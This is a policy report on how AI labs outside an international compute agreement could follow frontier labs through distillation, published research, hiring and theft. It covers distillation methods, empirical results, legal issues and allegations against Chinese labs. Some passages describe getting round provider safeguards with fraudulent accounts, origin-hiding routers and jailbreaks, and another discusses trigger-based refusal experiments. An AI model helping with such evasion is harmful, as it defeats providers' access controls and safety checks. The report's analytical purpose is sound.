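# How AI labs outside an international agreement could keep up with the frontier: distillation, published research, talent and espionage

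## What it means for an outside lab to follow the frontier

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date, including unreleased ones that outsiders know about. A handful of companies, most of them American, build them, and other labs follow some months behind. The followers advance partly through their own work and partly through channels that carry capability or knowledge from the leading labs: the answers that leading models give to customers, published research, researchers who change jobs, and stolen files. These channels matter to any plan for controlling advanced AI by treaty, because some states may refuse to join.

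### Members and non-members

No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted versions of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban would rule out some models that already exist. By the figures the paper cites, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. Members would also restrict some research, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year, which would steadily weaken a cap on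 computation alone.

States that distrust each other would want to verify compliance with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as the processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In practice, inspectors would need to know where the specialised chips are and what they are being used for. An agreement could also require members to guard their models and research against theft, since limiting what members build achieves little if others obtain copies.

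An outside lab is an AI developer in a state that has not joined the agreement. A capable one could build the system that members have agreed not to build. Its progress could also lead members to leave the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that the NATO states and China have signed, with weaker but not negligible developers outside it. If one of those developers gained a realistic chance of passing the members, Finke argues, a member might claim a fundamental change of circumstances, which international law accepts in narrow cases as a ground for leaving a treaty.

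Which labs count as outsiders depends on who signs. Both proposals include China, but an agreement among only the United States and its allies would leave Chinese labs outside. Most of the evidence about following comes from these labs because they now trail the American leaders, by about seven months on the estimate Finke uses. But no treaty is in force, so nobody has yet observed how a lab follows leaders that a treaty has slowed down.

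### Matching, keeping pace and overtaking

A lab "catching up" can mean different things. If the leaders reach capability level *c* at date *L(c)* and the follower reaches it at date *F(c)*, the follower's lag at that level is *F(c)* − *L(c)*.

A follower matches the leaders at a given capability level if it eventually reaches that level. It keeps a constant lag if it reaches each successive level the same number of months after they do, which requires improving as fast as they do. If the leaders speed up, the gap in capability widens even when the lag in months stays the same. The follower overtakes the leaders if it reaches some level before they do.

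The channels help much more with the first two of these than with the last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists three ways for a lab with little computing power to keep up: innovating faster than the leaders, replicating their innovations, or training on their models' output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that only faster innovation gives the lab a chance of overtaking the leaders. Training a weaker "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation, and it is possible only once somebody has built the teacher. Copying can still help a lab take the lead, because a lab that has nearly caught up needs a smaller discovery of its own to get ahead.

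### How developers make a model, and what a customer sees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, code and images. In pre-training, software runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, whenever it makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is poor at identifying what a user wants.

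Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that by training the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and human judges or software reward the good ones. For mathematics and programming, the reward can be automatic, since a program can check the answer. Developers have used RL to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (the reasoning trace) before giving a final answer.

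The company then releases the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, modify it and keep it permanently. Most leading companies instead sell access through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. The customer sometimes also sees part of the reasoning, but the weights, training data, code and failed experiments stay with the company.

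What can leak differs by stage of training. A customer can copy little from pre-training. Its secrets are the model's design, the data mixture and a good deal of know-how, which spread through papers, people who know them or stolen documents. Computing power cannot leak, so a follower that wants its own base model must find its own chips or start from weights someone else has published.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is far more exposed. It trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, which anyone who pays for API access can collect. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, says that distillation cannot copy a whole model but can let a developer speed up or skip parts of the work, especially creating training data.

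RL is somewhere in between. A customer sees the finished behaviour but not the attempts and rewards that produced it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that copying the visible behaviour of an RL-trained system is known to work badly on long tasks. The usual explanation is that the student model makes a small mistake, reaches a situation that the teacher's examples never covered, and makes another mistake. Reasoning traces would be more useful to a copier than final answers because they show how the model reached those answers, which gives companies a reason to withhold the traces. A follower can also use a leading model to score its own model's attempts during RL, but it still has to build the practice tasks and run the training.

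### What passes through each channel, and when it is illegal

The channels differ in what they give an outside lab, and most can be used lawfully or unlawfully. The table is based on a broad outline of US law, and other countries' rules differ.

| What passes | Lawful | Breach of contract | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs: answers, and reasoning traces where visible | Distilling one's own models, or others' with permission | Training a rival model against the provider's terms | Possibly, where the distiller uses false accounts to get around a cut-off |
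| Ideas: methods, results, the news that something works | Reading papers and rebuilding the method | Revealing what a confidentiality agreement covers | Acquiring trade secrets by theft |
| People: experience and judgement | Changing employers | Telling the new employer the old one's secrets | Carrying off secret files |
| Code, weights and internal documents | Using what the owner has released | Using them outside the licence | Breaking in, or paying an insider to copy them |

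The row on outputs is the disputed one. Distillation is ordinary practice, and Google distills its smaller Gemini models from its larger ones. But according to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), all the major language-model companies now say that distilling their models to train a competitor violates their terms of service.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that "theft", the word politicians often use for distillation, is wrong because the distiller never touches the weights or the source code. He adds that copyright does not fit, because an AI system cannot be an author, and that trade-secret law fits poorly, because a company can hardly call its model's answers secret when it gives them to anyone with an account. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* likewise treats contract as the main ground for a dispute. Toner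 is slightly more open to a trade-secret claim. She suggests that if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, a court could see that as taking a trade secret by improper means. Sokhansanj makes the fuller legal argument, but it rests on reading statutes and related cases, and a court could still disagree.

The way a lab gets access to a model for distillation may also create legal risk. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, merely breaking a website's terms does not generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But Sokhansanj thinks the Act could apply, with civil or even criminal consequences, if a provider cuts a customer off and the customer returns under a false identity. Congress may also change the law. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill that would open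 the way to sanctions on foreign distillers, and Johnson (2026) reported another bill in October 2026 in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

A thief can take a model's weights or a lab's algorithmic secrets. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which is a lot of data to move, but whoever gets them has the model. An algorithmic secret may be only a sentence long. A spy can copy it from an internal chat, and a researcher can carry it to a new job without taking a file, perhaps without even meaning to. This makes it hard to separate lawful job changes from the theft of secrets, although some cases are clear. In January 2026, a US jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, guilty in the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act.

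### Progress that owes nothing to a leak

A lab can also improve by its own efforts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names computing power, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress, and a follower can work on all three. According to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies buy American chips, smuggle some, and rent many more in data centres abroad. Chips help a follower a great deal, but they give it none of a leading lab's knowledge, so trade in them is not a channel in the sense used here.

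Chinese labs also invent methods, such as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that Epoch AI credits to DeepSeek. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compared ten technical reports on leading image-generating models and found that their developers had settled on nearly the same sequence of training stages, with GRPO as a standard tool in the last stage. A newcomer to image generation can therefore find most of the training recipe in published work, and part of it came from a lab that people usually describe as a follower.

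Observers disagree about how much the leaks contribute. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers follow so fast. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies may have intelligence that Toner, who relied on public information, lacked. A short lag alone cannot settle the question, because a lab with good researchers and enough chips would also have one.

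### One invented lab, through one year

Sorrel is an imaginary company in a country outside an agreement that caps computation. The leading labs inside the agreement still improve through better data and algorithms, gaining one point a month on a capability scale. On 1 January they are at 100 and Sorrel is at 88, the level they had reached a year earlier.

Sorrel breaks no rules in the first five months. In January its engineers read the published papers and choose a design. In March they start pre-training on rented chips, and along the way they find a better method of filtering data on their own. In May a leading lab announces a model that can run a software project for days. It publishes no details, but Sorrel's managers now know that such a model is possible, and they assign people to build one.

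In June Sorrel buys API access to a leading model, collects its answers to a large set of prompts and fine-tunes on them, which the provider's terms forbid. In July the provider notices and closes the account, and Sorrel opens new ones under other names, which may be a crime. In August it hires an engineer from a leading lab. She brings no files, but she mentions that her old team spent four months on an approach Sorrel is about to try, and that it never worked. Her move is lawful, but the remark, which saves Sorrel a great deal of computing, may breach her confidentiality agreement. In October a current employee of that lab sells Sorrel a copy of some internal training code, which is a crime. Sorrel spends the rest of the year on reinforcement learning, much of it on practice tasks that its own staff wrote.

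On 31 December, Sorrel scores 104 and the leaders score 112. The leaders passed 104 eight months earlier, so Sorrel has cut its lag from twelve months to eight. It has matched the leaders' January level but has not overtaken any of them. An outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell how many of the sixteen points Sorrel gained came from the filtering method, the answers, the lunch or the stolen code.

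Suppose the members freeze their models at 112. If most of Sorrel's gains come from copying, its progress will slow as it nears that level, because the leaders will have nothing newer for it to copy. If most come from its own chips and research, it will pass 112 in about six months at its present pace and keep going.

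## Distillation: how one model learns from another

When Sorrel bought a leading model's answers in June and fine-tuned its own model on them, it was using distillation. Google researchers gave the technique its name, but they used it to shrink models that they owned and could inspect. A lab that copies a rival's model through an API sees much less of that model, so it has to use other forms of distillation. How much the lab gains depends heavily on the size of its own model, the subject and the training that follows.

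### The original method

When Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wrote *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the most accurate systems were very large networks, or groups of networks whose predictions engineers averaged. Both cost too much to run for large numbers of users, so the researchers wanted a small model that behaved like the large one.

Hinton and colleagues trained the small model on the correct answers and on all the probabilities that the large model produced. An image classifier gives every label a probability. For a photograph of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. Both labels are wrong, but the ratio of their probabilities contains information about which things look alike that the label "BMW" alone does not. Hinton and colleagues call the large model's probabilities soft targets. A correct answer on its own is a hard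 target.

A network first computes a score for each option, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the logits are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the probability of option *i* is

*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the small ones become large enough to affect training. The distiller runs the teacher at a high temperature, trains the student to match it at the same temperature, and sets the student's temperature back to 1 for normal use.

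If the correct answers are available too, the student can train on both. Let H(*a*, *b*) = −Σ *aᵢ* ln *bᵢ* be the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the probabilities *b* fit the target *a*. Training then reduces the loss

Loss = (1 − *w*) · *T*² · H(*p*, *q*) + *w* · H(*y*, *q*′)

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature *T*, *q*′ is the student's at temperature 1, and *y* is the correct answer. A small weight *w* on the correct answer generally worked best. The factor *T*² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the effect of the soft targets on training by a factor of about *T*².

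Suppose a language model has to continue "The cat sat on the" and its whole vocabulary is *mat*, *sofa* and *moon*. The teacher's logits for the three words are 6, 4 and 0. Student A has logits 4, 2 and 0, and student B has 4, 0 and 2.

| Next word | Teacher, *T* = 1 | Teacher, *T* = 2 | Student A, *T* = 2 | Student B, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 87.9% | 70.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| sofa | 11.9% | 25.9% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
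| moon | 0.2% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |

If the correct answer is *mat*, both students have the same hard-target loss, 0.14, because both give *mat* 86.7% at normal temperature. On the soft targets at *T* = 2, A's loss is 0.74 and B's is 0.96. With *w* = 0.1, the full formula gives 2.67 for A and 3.48 for B. Training will therefore move B's probability from *moon* to *sofa*, although *sofa* was not the correct answer in any example.

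Hinton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then repeated the training with every 3 removed from the smaller network's images. After they corrected one number that made its probability for 3 too low, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned their shape from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

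### What a customer can copy through an API

A language model produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, at every position in a text. An API that returns only text shows the customer one token per position, drawn according to those probabilities. In the example above, the customer would see *mat* and would have to repeat the question many times to find out that *sofa* came second. The original method needs the probabilities, so it can't be used through such an API.

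Sampled text is still useful without the full probabilities. Lu (2025) points out in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, that training on sampled text has the same objective as training on the probabilities, since the samples are an unbiased estimate of them. Each example carries less information, so the distiller needs more of them.

The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. A developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about how developers train open models, puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts. He says that getting good prompts is often harder than getting the answers.

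Fine-tuning on reasoning traces works the same way, but the student model gets more to imitate. If the answer to a sum is 27, the answer alone is a token or two, while the trace may be several hundred tokens, including the choice of method, a mistake and the check that caught it.

As described earlier, a student that learns by imitation has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which is a weakness on long tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the student practises on its own attempts, which the teacher can grade. But a grade for a whole attempt contains little information. In Lu's example, the student learns that "21" was the wrong answer but not whether it made a mistake in the arithmetic or in the order of operations. Lambert adds that model graders are messy and that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders in large training runs.

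On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher grades every token of it. In the usual version, the grade is

ln(teacher's probability for the token) − ln(student's probability for the token)

Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54". The student gives "54" a probability of 40%, and the teacher gives it 0.1%, so the grade for that token is about −6. The two models agree on the tokens before it, so those score close to zero, and training mainly corrects the mistake. Lu compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, fine-tuning to watching a grandmaster, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves.

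Distillation can save a lot of computing. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model reached 70% on a mathematics competition with 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. This is Thinking Machines' own claim, but several Chinese model families, including Qwen3 and GLM-5, also use the method.

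This form of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text the *student* wrote, which a text-only API does not provide. An outside lab can therefore use it with its own large models or with open-weight ones, but not with a closed rival's. This fits Lambert's account of current practice, in which output from other companies' models matters mainly in fine-tuning and mid-training (concentrated training on selected data between pre-training and fine-tuning).

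### How much ability reaches the student

The first experiments in distilling ChatGPT were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights) on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the students' replies as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the students had copied its style much better than its knowledge. On standard tests, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

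Those students trained mostly on ordinary chat, and results improved once the teachers were reasoning models. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of examples from OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, and found that this was enough to do well on difficult mathematics. They also complained that other groups were doing the same without disclosing it.

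DeepSeek provided the best-known demonstration in January 2025. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) recounts how DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 generate about 800,000 worked solutions and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then fine-tuned six existing open models on them, without reinforcement learning. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students. The fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%.

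DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model, without R1's solutions, and that model reached only 47%. For a model of this size, imitating a strong teacher worked much better than trial and error. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see its full reasoning, which a customer of a closed model usually cannot. Competition mathematics also suits distillation unusually well, because a program can discard the teacher's wrong answers.

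*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models as teachers. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta with three billion parameters. The training problems came from two collections, roughly 5,000 from each: GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). Some copies of the student trained only on questions and correct answers, and others trained on traces from a commercial model.

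| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K the traces account for nearly all of the improvement. On MATH they add one to five points over training on plain answers. A likely explanation is that the student could already do most of the arithmetic in the easy GSM8K problems, and the traces mainly taught it to write out its steps. If so, the jump from under 1% to over 50% overstates how much new ability it gained. The competition problems in MATH need knowledge that such a small model cannot learn from a few thousand examples.

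A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In the main part of the same study, the teacher was an open model with seven billion parameters, itself one of DeepSeek's distilled students. The Llama student it taught reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, as good as the results with commercial models as teachers. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a model of the same size trained specifically to produce text that students learn well from. Its raw output taught students better than carefully edited traces from models orders of magnitude larger. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

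How the distiller uses the data also matters. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) revised the standard procedure of fine-tuning on a teacher's responses. They report that their four-billion-parameter student, built at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, beat several models of around 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks that they chose themselves.

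Some of the improvement credited to a teacher may come from the extra training itself. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American open model on the financial reasoning of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger Chinese model, and its scores rose. But a copy trained on its own output reached the same score. The researchers work for CTGT, which sells models to the finance industry, and they tested only one subject, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, few studies of distillation include this control, and without it a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the teacher and how much from the extra training.

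### When distillation beats ordinary training

A lab with a fixed amount of computing could spend it on ordinary training instead of distillation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., Apple, 2025) compares the two. If a teacher already exists, or if one teacher will serve many students, distillation produces a better student up to a certain amount of computing, and that amount grows predictably with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. If a lab has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, ordinary training is usually better.

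An outside lab is well placed to benefit from distillation because someone else has paid to train the teacher, and the lab pays only for the answers. This advantage is largest for a lab with little computing power and shrinks as the lab gets more. The Apple experiments used the teacher's full probabilities, so they indicate when distillation through an API is worthwhile but not exactly when it stops being worthwhile. In the same experiments, a stronger teacher could produce a worse student when the gap in ability was too great, which may partly explain why the best models are difficult to use as teachers.

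The student's developer still needs chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading American labs' industry body, says the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and partly on how much computing power is available to train on them.

### What reasoning traces are worth

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a study of how much a student gains from the reasoning that customers cannot see. Every run began with the same pre-trained student. In the baseline, the student trained on the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees. In the other condition, it had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI measured how much skill at cyberattacks passed to the student.

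After supervised fine-tuning, the students with exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then gave both kinds of student further reinforcement learning, and the difference became less clear. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), from the Spanish news site OKDiario, reports that the students with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget (the computing that a finished model may spend on a task) that OpenAI tested. At smaller budgets, the students that had seen only summaries were ahead. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted at higher inference budgets, but not that it reversed at lower ones.

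OpenAI concludes that hiding the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. The result gives this some support, since someone attempting a hard attack would probably let the model use as much computing as possible. But it also suggests that a follower with a good reinforcement learning programme can recover much of what it loses by seeing only summaries. OpenAI sells the models in question and wants governments to act against distillation, so independent replication would be useful.

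Outside evidence also suggests that summaries are useful for distillation. Allouah and colleagues varied what their student saw from the commercial models and found that it learned less from summaries than from full traces, but still a useful amount. Final answers alone were generally less informative. Lambert is more pessimistic about distilling without traces. He thinks that data without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on, and that serious distillers therefore get around the API's restrictions to obtain them.

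Reasoning traces are a shortcut, but a lab can do without them. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 began reinforcement learning "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces" and learned to reason during runs of thousands of steps. Microsoft has a great deal of computing power, and DeepSeek's comparison with the 32-billion-parameter model suggests that traces would be more useful to a lab with less.

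The traces may also become less useful with time. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training large models at the Chinese company ByteDance, gave this as a reason for not distilling in a December 2026 speech. IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026) reports that he expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave fewer and stranger readable traces for others to copy.

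### Whether safeguards pass to the student

A provider trains its model to refuse certain requests. It also uses separate programs to check what goes into and comes out of the model, and its staff investigate suspicious accounts. A distiller cannot copy these outside safeguards by training on the model's answers, but whether the distilled model also learns to refuse is an open question.

OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum warn that a student can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI gives the example of a student that trains on many harmless programming answers and so becomes better at breaking into computer systems. Such a student would see few refusals in training, because the distiller has little reason to ask for anything the teacher would refuse.

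Two experiments provide indirect evidence on this. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small teacher models to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger, and the teachers did so 99% to 100% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused about 1% of the triggered requests, roughly the same as before training. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 57.5% of them on average, and 85.5% in the best case.

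The results for knowledge were different. Mansurov and colleagues trained another teacher on science questions from a benchmark called ARC-Challenge, then had it answer unrelated prompts. A small student trained on these answers improved from 50% to 57% on test questions that neither model had seen. When the teacher had no science training, the student did not improve. Even training on lists of numbers from the science-trained teacher raised the student's score to 56%. Number lists would probably help an outside lab very little, though, because earlier research found that they pass on traits only when the teacher and student are built on the same base model.

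Yu and colleagues found something similar with censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions. The American model that learned finance from it did not become more censored.

Responses to a secret trigger, political censorship and refusals to help with a bioweapon are different behaviors, but each appears only when a particular kind of request comes up. A distiller who collects answers about software or finance will seldom make such requests. It is therefore reasonable to expect that ordinary refusals mostly will not transfer to the student either, though neither experiment measured this with a frontier model. The student would then have the safeguards that came with its base model and any that its own developer added, which could be good ones.

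### What distillation cannot supply

A student needs a capable base model, because the teacher's answers do little to make up for a weak one. DeepSeek's smallest student was trained on the same teacher's solutions as the 32-billion-parameter one but scored less than half as high.

Coverage is also limited, because the student improves mainly at what the distiller asked about. This focus can help a lab enter a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could write some physics prompts, get a frontier model's answers, and have a starting point in weeks, but only if someone at the lab knows which prompts to write.

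The lab then has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert says a first set of distilled examples is only the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and polishing the model's behaviour. An enormous amount of work, he says, separates that first set from a model like Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two strong Chinese open-weight models. He thinks distillation contributes less to a finished model than it used to. A few years ago, fine-tuning supplied most of what a model gained after pre-training. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance.

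A lab that uses distillation may also learn less about its own methods. According to IT之家's record of his speech, Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months. But he said that if a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data after pre-training, its scores jump and it can no longer tell whether its pre-training has improved. His point about measurement is sound and matters most to a lab that hopes to get ahead one day, although ByteDance has an obvious interest in presenting itself as a company that does not copy.

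Whether a student can overtake its teacher depends on what "teacher" means and on what the student does besides imitating. A student trained on everything the teacher produces learns to copy its mistakes too, and a perfect copy would be exactly as good as the teacher. But the distiller can choose which of the teacher's answers to use. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If the distiller asks for eight solutions to each problem and keeps only the correct ones, it will have at least one for about 98% of the problems (1 − 0.6⁸). The student then trains on much better work than the teacher's average. Huang and colleagues reported that their student did better on AIME than o1-preview, the version of o1 that OpenAI was selling at the time. This method works far less well for essays or business plans, because the distiller has to be able to check the answers.

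Several teachers together can also produce a student better than any one of them. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten models of equal size. A single model with ordinary training classified 58.9% of the sound frames correctly, and the averaged predictions were correct for 61.1%. A student the same size as one of the ten, trained on those averages, reached 60.8%. An outside lab with access to several companies' models could try something similar.

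The remaining route is reinforcement learning after distillation, in which the student model learns from its own successful attempts instead of the teacher's answers. The lab's progress then depends on its own practice tasks, ways of checking answers, and chips.

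## Covert distillation: the allegations against Chinese labs

Some leading American AI companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, and also refuse to sell to Chinese labs. Since January 2025, American AI companies and US agencies have accused at least eight Chinese labs of getting the answers anyway, mostly through false accounts and middlemen. The accusers hold nearly all the evidence and have published counts and descriptions but not the underlying logs, so outsiders can check little more than dates and a few public documents.

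### Where ordinary distillation ends

Distillation is covert when the distiller deceives a provider to get around its terms or access limits. A lab that distils its own models deceives nobody, and even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company's first public accusation against Chinese labs, calls this legitimate. An owner may also let others distil its models. OpenAI, for example, offers business customers tools for making custom models by distillation, according to CNAS.

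Training on an open-weight model's answers is usually ordinary too. A lab that has downloaded the weights can generate answers on its own chips without deceiving a provider, although some licences set conditions on how it may use those answers.

Academic research is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports a Reuters review of Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and it is debatable whether a university experiment competes with OpenAI. But the researchers published what they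 did, so their distillation was not covert unless they lied to get access to o1, which Reuters does not allege.

A company can distill a model openly without having permission. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. Alibaba competes with OpenAI, so this may have breached OpenAI's terms.

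A lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names to collect millions of answers is distilling covertly by any definition. But a lab can also buy the answers second-hand. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. If so, SenseTime did not lie to Anthropic to get them, because it got them through middlemen who had recorded their customers' conversations.

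The accusers define the practice differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another, whether or not it is hidden. Anthropic's "illicit distillation" must also be covert and on an industrial scale. CNAS's definition depends on who benefits, so it would exclude an American start-up that used the same false accounts, unless the start-up was working for a foreign adversary. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, treats authorisation as the key distinction, and on that test Alibaba's published work might count against the company.

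### The first accusations

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said that DeepSeek may have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. MindStudio, a software company, writes that Microsoft's security team had reportedly detected large-scale extraction by accounts linked to DeepSeek, but this report is second-hand. OpenAI published no logs that would have let outsiders test the claim.

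In February 2026, OpenAI gave the House Select Committee on China more detail. Just Security quotes its allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs automatically. OpenAI also said the employees got around its access restrictions by sending requests through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Only OpenAI and the router operators would have the records to confirm these allegations.

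On 23 February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, which would let Claude act as a judge in reinforcement learning. In others, it asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its models to steer away from censored topics.

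Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Outsiders can come closest to checking the MiniMax case, because they can compare release dates with the company's public product plans, though only Anthropic can see the traffic to its models. Anthropic says the campaign's timing fitted those plans, and that it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

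The US government took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. He accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) to copy American models.

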